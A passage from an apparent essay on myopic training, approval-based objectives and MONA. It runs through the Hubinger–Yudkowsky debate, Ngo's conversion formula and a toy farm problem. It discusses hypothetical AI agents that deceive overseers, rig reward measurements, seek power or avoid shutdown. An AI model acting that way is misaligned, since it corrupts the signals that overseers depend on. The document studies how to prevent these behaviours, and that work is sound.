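| Match the farmer whose agent registered most | 0 | 0 | 1 | rig |

The designers wanted a large harvest, though none of the ten agents had that objective. The designers' method of choosing a farmer rewarded tampering just as discounted reward does, but more slowly. We can use Hubinger's test to assess the agent's incentives, but we also need to know who chose the standard and what evidence they used.

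### The dispute between Hubinger and Yudkowsky

Hubinger's critics made a similar point in November 2021, when he made imitation part of a larger plan. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, 2021) sketched how developers might make AI safe while still using current machine learning methods (the meaning of "prosaic" here). They would first describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI and never have a reason to deceive. Hubinger's best guess was agents that care only about their next action. Developers would then build tools to check whether a model belongs to this class, start with a model too weak to deceive anyone, and keep it in the class as training made it stronger. If they succeeded, ordinary testing would be much more informative, because a model that behaved well in a test wouldn't be pretending.

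Hubinger expected the checking tools to be the hardest part. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the hardest part was describing the class of agents at all. He compared this to belling the cat, and the other steps to discussing what to do afterwards. He asked how a myopic system could design a nanotechnology device, which must have chosen effects in the world over hours and days. He argued that such a system does far-sighted work even if its parts look short-sighted.

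The commenter TekhneMakre interpreted this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans bring about specific distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about those consequences. So if you build a far-sighted planner out of short-sighted parts, either the parts weren't really short-sighted or the whole is a far-sighted reasoner. Yudkowsky replied "Endorsed." John Wentworth, another safety researcher, guessed Yudkowsky would say that the long-term optimisation had moved into HCH, which had become the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that wasn't capable enough.

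Turner later gave a reason to believe the law. Suppose two roads lead to the shop and one may be closed. Someone who always gets there must behave differently depending on which road is open. Likewise, a plan that reliably works despite many hidden obstacles must come from something that takes them into account.

Hubinger accepted all this but said it missed his proposal, which was for a single powerful optimiser rather than a collection of short-sighted parts. The optimiser would aim to produce the action HCH would produce, and would reason about distant consequences as much as it needed to for that purpose. Both sides therefore agree that something has to do the long-term reasoning, but they disagree about whether an agent that does it must also be dangerous.

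Another commenter, dxu, tried to state Yudkowsky's side as a dilemma. If HCH would sometimes deceive people, an accurate imitation will too. An imitation too crude to reproduce the deception will also be too crude to reproduce the planning that made HCH worth imitating. Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceiver produces deception, and said that designers should imitate something that doesn't deceive. He thought HCH was probably safe but too weak.

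To get more capability, he suggested asking the agent for the hypothesis that maximises HCH's prior probability times the likelihood of the data. The prior is HCH's judgement of how plausible a hypothesis is before seeing the data, and the likelihood measures how well the hypothesis fits the data. This lets the agent find hypotheses HCH would never have thought of, but the agent also searches hard for whatever HCH rates highly, including any hypotheses it overrates. An agent that only imitates HCH has less incentive to look for those mistakes.

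Edouard Harris, also in the comments, retold the argument with a man called Bob, whom everyone trusts. A simulation of Bob running a million times faster could spend a million subjective years on a problem in one year. Nobody can simulate Bob, so in the example developers train a model to imitate him and speed that up instead. Harris thought the difficulty was finding a Bob who deserved the trust. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the copying. He thought nobody would have an accurate copy of Bob until many years after the world would otherwise have ended, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill you.

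Hubinger agreed that this would be a good reply to anyone who relied on training a model to act like Bob, because such a model would probably have other goals that happened to produce Bob-like behaviour. But he was talking about a model that actually aims to match Bob.

Even that model might seize computing power to imitate Bob better. Hubinger thought that an objective over actions removes this motive, because an agent that cares only about its present action has no use for computers that arrive after it has acted. He cited a proof by Turner that instrumental convergence disappears when objectives are about histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world. The proof doesn't rule out power-seeking, because instrumental convergence is a claim about most objectives, and a particular objective can favour seizing power even where most don't. For example, the list that gives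 rigging 18 points is an objective over actions, and it favours tampering. Hubinger himself said that an objective over actions isn't quite enough.

His solution also needs what he calls a "robust" Cartesian boundary, meaning that the agent must keep essentially the same idea of what its actions are, whatever else it learns about the world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* concedes that no such boundary exists in nature. If an agent came to think of itself as the whole universe, an objective over its own actions would become an objective over the state of the universe. The paper offers as partial reassurance that people carried on much as before when they found out they were made of atoms.

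Current AI agents have a boundary of sorts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a learned core connected by a symbolic interface to software that engineers built around it. Developers can therefore say exactly which text counts as an action, but they can't infer that the model has learned the same boundary.

### Thinking about the long term and caring about it

TekhneMakre also made a separate argument, which I think is harder to answer than the conservation law.

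An agent has to think about distant consequences to give correct answers about them. By default, it will come to want some of those consequences, and it will then almost certainly deceive people to get them. TekhneMakre allowed that an agent could think about the long term without caring about it, but thought this very unnatural. On this view, if you searched the programs that can think about the long term, the first thousand you found would also care about it.

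Hubinger granted that this might happen by default, but not that it had to. He asked how a model whose only goal was to imitate him would come to deceive anyone if he never would. TekhneMakre answered that training might never produce a model with only that goal, or might later cause such a model to scheme. Hubinger agreed that this was the hardest part of the plan.

Richard Ngo made the worry more specific by arguing that a model that imitates HCH has to do long-term planning anyway, so it might more naturally learn HCH's own long-term goals than the goal of imitating HCH. Hubinger replied that he never meant to rely on imitation training alone, which is why the plan includes tools for checking what kind of model the training has produced. He pointed to LCDT to show that the agents he wanted were at least possible. Joe Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives Hubinger was worried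 about, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful", because an LCDT agent reasons badly about any agents inside the process it is imitating.

Someone can think about an outcome without caring about it. A crime writer, for example, can work out how to hide a body without wanting anyone dead. But we can't infer from this how often training would separate the two, and neither side in 2021 had experiments to settle the question.

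Steven Byrnes suggested that a model imitating a far-sighted person plans ahead within that person's world but may still be short-sighted about its own training, where the deception Hubinger fears would take place. This distinction makes the question easier to test, since one could check whether a model that plans a company's next ten years also plans for its own next update. Byrnes added an exception for a process clever enough to work out that it was running in a simulation and try to get out.

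### Rules and virtues

Imitation is only one kind of objective over actions. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, hopes to get much of the safety of advanced AI from motives that resemble moral rules and virtues. An agent with a rule against lying judges an action by whether it involves lying. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells, so it will refuse to lie now even if refusing leads it to tell five lies later. A virtuous agent similarly judges an action by how virtuous it is.

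Carlsmith wants AI to treat instructions in this way, rejecting any action that doesn't follow them, even if obeying now means someone will shut it down and it will never obey again. Such an AI isn't trying to maximise its lifetime obedience, so it lacks the motive to avoid shutdown that came from adding up points with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

Such an agent can still work towards distant goals. If you tell it to make money over the next ten years, it tries to make money, because that is what following the instruction means. Carlsmith calls this "constitutively instrumental" and compares it to a virtuous person who works hard to save children because virtue requires it. He also notices Demski's problem, that "Choose the action that maximises the number of paperclips" is a motive about actions, but he sets such cases aside because they are really about outcomes.

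Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will tend to act as if they were maximising a single consistent utility function, because agents that don't will waste opportunities. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* notes that this argument starts from preferences over future states of the world, which it contrasts with other kinds of preference. Carlsmith replies that a rule-follower can have consistent preferences at any one time. At noon it cares about not lying at noon, and at one o'clock it cares about not lying at one o'clock. The theorems behind Yudkowsky's argument don't forbid an agent's utility function from changing in this way. Carlsmith adds that if following rules does put an agent at a disadvantage, we need to know how large the disadvantage is before we conclude that powerful agents will abandon the rules.

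He takes the "nearest unblocked strategy" worry more seriously. An agent that wants a distant outcome and also has a rule against one way of getting it will look for a similar way that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the agent in the seed problem maximises discounted reward at γ = 0.9, but loses 10 points if it touches the scales. Rigging is now worth 8 and planting is worth 9, so it plants honestly. But if it can plant the seed and arrange for the sacks to be soaking wet when someone weighs them, the harvest registers as 20 without the agent touching the scales, which makes that plan worth 18.

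The penalty may also be too small. If the honest crop were worth 100 instead of 10, planting would be worth 90 and rigging would be worth 170 after the penalty. An infinite penalty would rule out rigging, but Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea. He expects that giving a constraint too much weight would make an AI too cautious about breaking it to be much use.

The problem is worst when an AI has a great many easy ways to take power. Carlsmith thinks it would then affect even an AI with ideal human morals, so he wants developers to close off as many of these ways as they can. How the AI's motives fit together also matters. In the wet-sack example, the agent wants a large registered harvest and the rule gets in its way. An agent that grows wheat only because its instructions say to has no separate wish for a large number on the scales. If it learns to follow instructions slightly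 wrongly, its effort to grow wheat may weaken too, and Carlsmith thinks an AI that has become less useful is easier to deal with than one that has gone rogue. This arrangement doesn't help if the instructions themselves ask for the largest registered harvest.

Carlsmith also suspects that rules tolerate mistakes better than goals do. If your friend's idea of honesty differs slightly from yours, you can still usually trust him not to lie to you, but you might not want him to redesign the universe according to values slightly different from yours. A rule mostly has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, whereas an agent that pursues a goal as hard as it can will end up in the cases where a small mistake in the goal matters most. He presents this as an intuition and would like to see more rigorous arguments.

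Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) combines virtues with rules. Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", with a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic says that fixed rules make a model easier to predict and test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. A virtuous agent presumably also cares how things turn out, so this isn't purely an objective over actions. Some people would prefer a model that merely obeys, because a model that cares about the greater good might decide that it must escape human control to serve it.

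### Three questions to ask of any proposal

We can compare these objectives, and other alternatives to discounted reward, by asking who forecasts the long-term effects, which later variables the agent has an incentive to control, and what happens when the forecast is wrong.

Suppose the soil is barren and nothing will ever grow. An agent that maximises discounted reward makes its own forecasts, and every later reward and state carries a control incentive. But after planting a few seeds and getting nothing, it lowers its estimate for planting below 3 and starts eating the seeds. If it can rig the scales to register a crop that isn't there, it may learn to do that instead.

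An agent that imitates the farmer relies on her forecast and has no control incentive on the harvest or the scales. It will keep planting for as long as she would, losing 3 each time. Someone has to notice that the field is empty and tell her, and they should check the field itself rather than rely on the scales.

An agent with a long-term goal and a rule against touching the scales makes its own forecasts, and it will stop planting when the crops fail. But it still has a control incentive over the scales' reading, so the designers have to predict every way it might change that reading. If they overlook the fact that wet sacks weigh more, for example, the agent has a reason to discover it.

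## Turning approval of actions into reward, and what the conversion shows

In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that an agent that follows the farmer's scores is closer than it seems to one that maximises discounted reward. However an overseer scores actions, those scores are the optimal action values for some reward. A far-sighted agent that maximised this reward would make the same choices as a short-sighted agent that maximised the scores. Ngo concluded that training with γ = 0 does little for safety in itself and makes useful agents much harder to train. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted the mathematics, but he and Turner thought it left out the main reason for training on approval.

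Ngo writes M(s, a) for the overseer's approval of taking action a in state s. The overseer sets this score without waiting to see the action's consequences, though the score may take a forecast of them into account. Ngo counts the agent's thoughts during a step as part of its action, so the overseer can also give a low score to a manipulative plan before the agent carries it out. Imitation is a special case, in which approval depends on how closely the agent's behaviour matches the overseer's.

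### The conversion formula

Ngo's reward is the approval of an action minus the discounted approval of the best action available next:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of M(s′, a′)]

The E averages over the states s′ that the action might lead to. If the action ends the episode, there is nothing to subtract.

The proof takes a few lines. The optimal action value Q for the reward R has to satisfy the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]. If we try M as the solution, the right-hand side becomes

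M(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of M(s′, a′)] + γ E[max over a′ of M(s′, a′)] = M(s, a)

so M satisfies the equation. It is also the only bounded function that does. Suppose there were two, and the largest gap between them was d. Their right-hand sides differ only in the last term, and so by at most γd. But each function equals its own right-hand side, so d is at most γd, and for γ below 1 that forces d to be 0. At γ = 1 this step fails. In the seed problem, the value of tending would then be whichever is larger, 10 or itself, and any number from 10 upwards satisfies that.

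With the farmer's approvals at γ = 0.9, the formula gives back the rewards the seed problem began with.

| Action | Approval | Best approval next | Subtract | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 3 | none | 0 | 3 |
| Plant | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Harvest | 10 | none | 0 | 10 |
| Tend | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Ngo concluded from this that seemingly myopic training can favour just as much long-range planning as non-myopic training does. An agent has to anticipate the harvest to work out that planting deserves a 9, whether it learns from the rewards or from the approvals. Shah agreed, and said he had never thought of short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of myopic training.

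The formula also works for approvals that weren't derived from rewards. Suppose the farmer objects to rigging the scales and scores it 0, but would still give harvesting a 10 afterwards. The converted reward for rigging is 0 − 9 = −9. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards gets −9 + 9 = 0 if it rigs the scales and harvests, and 9 if it plants honestly and harvests, so it plants honestly. It looks as far ahead as the agent that rigged the scales in the original problem. The two agents differ only in what they are rewarded for, which is good evidence for the critics who think "myopia" names the wrong property.

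Turner noted that, for the equivalence to hold, the reward generally has to depend on the action as well as on the state of the world. Suppose two ways of planting leave the field in exactly the same state, but the farmer approves of only one. A reward that depends only on the state of the field would be the same for both. So Ngo's formula can turn an objective over actions into something a far-sighted agent can maximise, but the result is still partly an objective over actions, and the conversion doesn't show that every approval function is equivalent to a preference for some outcome.

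### Adding up approvals as if they were rewards

A developer could easily forget the subtraction in the formula and feed the farmer's approvals directly into an ordinary reinforcement learning program as rewards. At γ = 0.9, an agent that tends the crop forever would then collect 9 at every step, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, while harvesting would end the episode with 10, so the agent never harvests. With these approvals, the same thing happens at any discount factor above 0.1. The farmer gave tending a 9 because it leads to a harvest, but the agent can collect the 9 at every step without ever harvesting.

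*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this mistake in a small example. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching a second state, where the reward is −1. The second state is worth visiting only because the agent can go on from there to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

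Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now somebody gives the second state a reward of 5, because good things follow from it. Under the new measure, an agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays, and by the original measure it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into reward has this effect, provided the goal is rewarding enough and takes long enough to reach again.

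They expect trouble wherever a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit and a state that leads to it is easy to revisit. The seed problem has both features, because harvesting ends the episode and the agent can keep tending indefinitely.

The mistake can also happen by accident. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, but they probably also care about the state the agent ends in. Marklund and colleagues assume that people add the value of that final state to the rewards along the way. They prove that if each clip shows a single step, and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward function is actually the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the usual method learns a mixture of reward and value.

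Marklund and colleagues take their real cases from experiments in which Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward gave credit for being close to success. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of the mistake is probably too strict to fit real reward functions, but the ladder case closely resembles the endless tending in the seed problem.

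Subtracting the value of the best action in the same state from an action's value also prevents the mistake. The result, called the optimal advantage, measures how much the agent loses by not choosing the best action. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people's choices between clips often reflect advantage, and they examine what happens when developers treat advantage as reward.

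| Action | Approval | Ngo's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Plant | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Harvest | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tend | 9 | 0 | −1 |

If the learned advantages are exact, treating them as rewards does no harm. The best action in every state scores 0, so the highest possible total is 0, which an agent gets by taking the best action every time. Tending for ever now totals −10. The best policy is the same for any discount factor, including γ = 0. Knox and colleagues connect this with reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning by adding rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Advantage is the original reward after the most helpful possible shaping, because the agent can identify the right action from the immediate reward alone.

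Learned advantages contain errors. If people always compare clips of equal length, adding the same number to every score doesn't change how likely they are to choose each clip, so the data can't determine that number. Suppose every score is 2 too high, so that harvesting scores 2 and tending scores 1. An agent that takes the action with the higher score still harvests, but one that maximises the sum of scores discounted at γ = 0.9 can get 10 by tending for ever, so it never harvests.

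Knox and colleagues tested this reasoning in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using preferences that a program generated according to their theory. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they correctly predicted the better agent from whether an agent could collect a positive total by going round a loop. Lowering all the scores in each state until the best was 0 removed the difference. Knox and colleagues advise against this in practice, though, because it could change the best policy if people's choices actually reflected plain reward. They think it is simpler and better to take the action with the highest score.

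Chatbot developers already do something like this. Knox and colleagues point out that the standard method of tuning a chatbot on people's preferences treats each reply as a separate problem, which amounts to setting γ to 0 across the turns of a conversation. That would be a strange choice if the learned score were a reward, since what the chatbot says now affects the rest of the conversation. But it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes those effects, so scores from later turns don't need to be added. This reinterpretation doesn't show that raters judge later effects well, and Denton and colleagues' review suggests that they often miss slow harms.

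### Retraining on what happened

So far the approvals have stayed fixed. In practice, developers often replace an overseer's forecasts with predictions learned from results, which changes the incentives even if the agent only ever picks the highest-scoring action.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses recommender systems of this kind. In 2016, for example, YouTube's recommender aimed at the total time a user would spend watching in a session. Such a system predicts this total for each video it could show next and picks the video with the highest prediction, without planning a sequence of videos. But its developers keep collecting data on what users do and retraining the predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a form of policy iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the policy that maximises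 long-term reward. Each retraining estimates the action values of the current policy, and each deployment switches to the actions with the highest estimates. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The seed problem needs two rounds. Suppose the agent starts with a policy of always tending the crop in state B, and its developers measure what each action is worth under that policy at γ = 0.9. Planting is worth 0, because the agent never harvests.

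| Policy measured | Eat | Plant | Harvest | Tend | New choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tend in B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | eat, harvest |
| After round one | 3 | 9 | 10 | 9 | plant, harvest |
| After round two | 3 | 9 | 10 | 9 | no change |

In round one the agent learns to harvest if it is ever in B, but it still eats the seed in A. Once the developers measure the new policy, planting scores 9, so the agent plants in round two. If the agent can also rig the scales, and the developers read the harvest from them, rigging scores 0 in round one and 18 in round two. The agent then rigs the scales in round two, even though it compares only the scores of its present actions.

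Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is the longest horizon in the measurements it learns from. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their results for other reasons. The cycle also needs some variety in the data. If developers only ever saw an agent choose tending, they would never learn that harvesting yields 10. A recommender may therefore not have become a far-sighted optimiser, but setting γ to 0 does not rule it out.

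### Are mistakes in approval less dangerous?

Shah granted that perfect approvals could be turned into perfect rewards, but he thought that small errors in a reward can favour catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Simple rewards tend to make power useful to the agent, but approval does so only if the overseer approves of gaining power. In the boat race, a person who scored each move wouldn't have approved of driving in circles. Ngo could answer that a person handing out rewards wouldn't have rewarded it either, and Shah basically agreed. His claim was that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

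Ngo's formula can illustrate Shah's point. Suppose the farmer scores everything correctly, except that if somebody has already rigged the scales, she believes the reading and gives harvesting a 20 instead of a 10. An agent that follows her approvals still plants in state A, because it compares 9 for planting with 0 for rigging. A designer who makes the same mistake when writing rewards recreates the original problem, in which the far-sighted agent rigs the scales.

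If we convert the farmer's faulty approvals into rewards, the mistake appears twice. The reward for harvesting on rigged scales rises from 10 to 20, and the reward for rigging falls from −9 to −18. For an agent in state A the two changes cancel, since −18 + 0.9 × 20 = 0. A far-sighted agent trained on these converted rewards would therefore plant honestly too. But a designer is unlikely to make two offsetting errors like these by accident. The equivalence implies that a safe reward exists for every safe set of approvals, but it doesn't show how likely people are to write one.

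Ngo replied that an error should be judged by how small it is in the process that produces the approvals, rather than by how few states it affects. If the farmer mistakenly believes that tampering makes the scales more accurate, she will also give rigging an approval of 18. Ngo's example was a supervisor who approves of actions to the extent that they will lead to collecting more berries. The agent then learns to do whatever collects berries, including gaining power, just as it would if it got a reward for each berry. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world to get berries.

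In the same discussion, Abram Demski suggested defining myopic training as training in which small errors in the training signal are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. He thought independent errors in HCH's answers would be fine, but a wrong conclusion about human values that spread through the whole tree of assistants would not. He didn't see how to turn this distinction into a definition.

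Shah's point seems right for isolated mistakes, because a mistaken approval affects only the choice it applies to, while a mistaken reward affects every earlier choice that can lead to it. His point is much weaker for mistaken beliefs, which can distort an overseer's scores everywhere. The debaters had no measurements of which kind of mistake is more common in practice.

### Who works out what leads to what

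Shah also asked why anyone with good approvals would want to convert them. The conversion discards the overseer's work in figuring out which actions lead to good results, and the agent then has to repeat it. Ngo agreed that after a simple conversion, the myopic method would train better. Like Leike and colleagues, he objected to the work needed to produce the approvals. He thought the overseer might need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent, and that approving or disapproving of each of AlphaGo's moves would have set the program back by years or decades.

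Shah replied that the overseer can be more intelligent than the agent. In iterated amplification, a person judges with the help of many copies of an AI, each working on part of the question. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and each benefits from the other's criticism. An agent trained this way could be better than any person but still weaker than the combined overseer. Ngo thought amplification was an important research direction, but didn't see why its overseer should produce approvals rather than rewards.

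Their remaining disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that the overseer of any very capable agent would have to predict what each action leads to and score the result, so approval would amount to a reward for predicted outcomes. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. He mentioned that most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach this verdict by predicting outcomes. He conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

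The organ example shows that some approvals don't come from forecasts, but these are mostly prohibitions. They would help the farmer score the act of rigging the scales, but she would need a forecast to choose between wheat and barley, or to decide which of a thousand new fertilisers to try. Ngo is right that using approval doesn't remove the need for that forecast.

### Can separate approvals add up to seeking power?

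Turner compared two ways of asking an AI for a fun day out. In the first, the AI gets a reward when he has a fun day. If the reward measures this imperfectly, the best policy is to take over the world to secure the reward, even though he doesn't have much fun. In the second, the AI follows his approval of each action, which depends on whether he thinks the action will lead to fun. A takeover would then require him to approve of a long series of steps. He thought many "quasi-independently predicted approval judgments" would have to combine into a dangerous policy, and he wasn't convinced they would.

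Ngo denied that the judgements are independent, because the overseer scores every action by the same standard. If a takeover needs ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance that all ten are approved is one in ten billion. But if a single false belief would make all ten look good, and there is a 10% chance that the overseer holds it, the chance is 10%.

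Turner asked why even a successful manipulator would seek power, since an agent could earn high approval by flattering him at every step without acquiring anything. Ngo answered that to train a capable agent, the overseer has to approve of actions according to how much they help to reach valuable states, and gaining power helps an agent reach them. If the overseer would notice and object to unauthorised power-seeking, a designer who could notice it equally well could penalise it in the reward. Turner thought this was probably the crux, but didn't have time to pursue it. He also realised that he had been thinking of agents with myopic cognition, while Ngo was talking about myopic training.

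Turner made a stronger objection to using the formula as evidence of danger. Suppose each approval is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. Its behaviour is then random too, yet Ngo's formula still gives a reward for which that behaviour is optimal. If the existence of such a reward were a sign of power-seeking, random behaviour would count as power-seeking. So any argument that approval leads agents to seek power must rely on assumptions about how the overseer assigns approval. I think this objection succeeds, and Ngo tries to meet this requirement in the berry example by describing a particular overseer.

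Ngo's point about equal ability to notice tampering is harder to assess. A designer who writes a reward has to think of the scales beforehand, whereas an overseer who scores each action only has to recognise tampering when it happens. Ngo allowed that myopic training forces supervisors to keep watching, but said they could watch just as carefully in ordinary training. They could, but a reward function with no term for the scales lets the agent rig them unless somebody steps in, whereas a wary overseer gives a low score to any action she doesn't understand. This advantage shrinks if developers replace her with a model that predicts her scores, since the agent may then find actions that the model overrates. Another commenter thought that an agent able to search every possible action for the highest approval might well find something that looked like taking over the world, but expected more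 realistic agents to manipulate only Turner and his immediate surroundings.

### Letting the overseer see what happens next

The agent might also interfere with the scores. Ngo said his equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its training. Suppose the far-sighted agent trains on the converted rewards, which give −9 for rigging, but rigging also overwrites the reward signal so that the harvest gives 30. Rigging is then worth −9 + 27 = 18, and the agent does it. An agent that follows the farmer's approval with γ = 0 still gets 0 for rigging and 9 for planting.

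Ngo considered this difference real but unimportant, because with basic precautions, an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to find a way to rewrite its own training code. An agent that managed it would already have wanted to, and training should prevent that desire from developing. This argument is less reassuring about agents that already know how to program, because they don't need luck to find such an action. It also covers only the training code, but many rewards depend on things in the world that are far easier to reach, such as scales.

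Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell whether it was good until the reply arrives. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and reward the agent when a good reply comes, and the learning algorithm will credit the earlier email. In myopic training, the overseer has to score the email immediately. Shah proposed letting the overseer watch the whole sequence of events and then score each action separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would make training much easier. An overseer could judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody had tried it.

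But scoring actions in retrospect also restores the incentive that myopic training was supposed to remove. If a series of actions tricks the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful, she will approve of all of them. She thereby credits the earlier actions herself, so the agent doesn't have to work out which ones led to the result. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over some number of steps should score the actions before that many steps have passed.

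In an example from Carroll and colleagues, when Bob judges the outcome matters more than the discount factor. A recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would score this −100 beforehand, but +100 once he believes the theories. A recommender that optimises only a single step has a reason to convert him if it uses his later score, but leaves him alone if it uses his earlier one.

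Scoring in advance doesn't guarantee protection either, according to Ngo. A supervisor who predicts the propaganda novel in his example only vaguely, and so escapes its influence, may be unable to supervise anything complicated. He argued that to train an agent to build a rocket, she would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it would need. He thought engineering usually depends on fine detail even more than persuasion does, so forecasts good enough for the rocket would also be good enough to reproduce the propaganda.

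This comparison seems too pessimistic about engineering. A supervisor can check a bolt against a drawing that other people approved earlier, without imagining the whole launch. Somebody still has to judge the drawing, but dividing the work spares any one person from having to foresee everything. Hubinger noted that imitation is another exception, because the overseer never evaluates the agent's actions and the agent gains nothing by making them look good to her. Ngo accepted this, but didn't expect imitation to keep up with other methods.

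Filan (2025) describes MONA as optimising actions myopically against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. On this description, the human judges actions in advance. The farmer can judge in advance and still learn from experience by using past harvests to score this year's planting. But if she learned about those harvests from the scales, she is repeating the cycle that Carroll and colleagues describe, and in a later season she may start to approve of rigging. To avoid this, she has to measure past harvests in a way the agent couldn't have affected.

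## One-step optimisation with far-sighted approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an agent with γ = 0 on scores that include an overseer's forecast of each action's consequences. The overseer must score each action without waiting to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the method in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. They wanted to prevent bad behaviour that nobody can spot. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, but they can't if an agent's plan is too clever for them to see what is wrong with it.

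### The idea before MONA

In 2014 the safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. He offered this as an alternative to building machines that pursue goals and trying to make sure those goals are good.

Other researchers arrived at similar methods because they wanted people to train agents by hand. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and praises or criticises what it does. The agent learns to predict this feedback and takes whichever action it expects the person to like most. In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH after finding that people's feedback depends on how the agent already behaves. People praise an improvement at first and stop once it becomes normal, so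 COACH treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues cite both groups as finding that people's feedback often reflects foresight and that an agent can optimise it one step at a time. Neither group was studying reward hacking.

The method most similar to MONA is process supervision, in which developers score each step of a piece of work as well as the result. David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, told Filan that the project began as a study of process supervision, and that some people had used the term for exactly what MONA does. The term now usually means scoring every step and then training the agent to maximise the sum of the scores. An agent trained this way can still gain from an early step that makes a high score easier to get later.

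### The objective and its one rule

At each step, a MONA agent takes the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The farmer's approvals in Ngo's conversion formula included the immediate reward. Here we keep the two apart, so eating the seed has a reward of 3 and an approval of 0, because nothing follows it.

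The overseer's approval must not depend on the observed results of the action. She can still consider consequences as far into the future as she likes. She can ask other AI systems for help, use a model trained on people's preferences, or commission a research project that takes far longer than the agent took to act.

We can see what the rule does by adding a branch to the seed problem. In state A, the agent can now rig the scales without planting anything. This gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state C, where the agent can record a false harvest of 100 and end the episode. Under ordinary training with γ = 0.9, rigging has a value of 90. The farmer may not know what the agent is doing to the scales, but she can see that it hasn't planted any seed. She expects no harvest, so she gives rigging an approval of 0.

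| Action | Immediate reward | Value in ordinary training | Approval | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Plant | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rig | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent rigs the scales, while the MONA agent plants the seed. This works even if the farmer doesn't detect the fraud, as long as she sees no good reason for what the agent is doing. Lindner expects the early steps of a multi-step reward hack to look strange to people, who will then score them lower than sensible steps even if they can't say what is wrong. Filan compared such steps to an investment, in which the agent gives up a little reward now for a later return that one-step training never credits to it.

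MONA removes the agent's incentive to go to state C. But if the agent found itself there anyway, perhaps because somebody else had broken the scales, it would still record the false harvest, because doing so gives an immediate reward of 100. To prevent that, the farmer would have to recognise the fraud when it happened and disapprove of it by more than 100 points.

### What the theorem removes and what it leaves

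Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result using the graph test of Everitt and colleagues. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent's utility at each step consists only of that step's reward and approval, so when it acts, it has a control incentive over the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward (Theorem 3.1).

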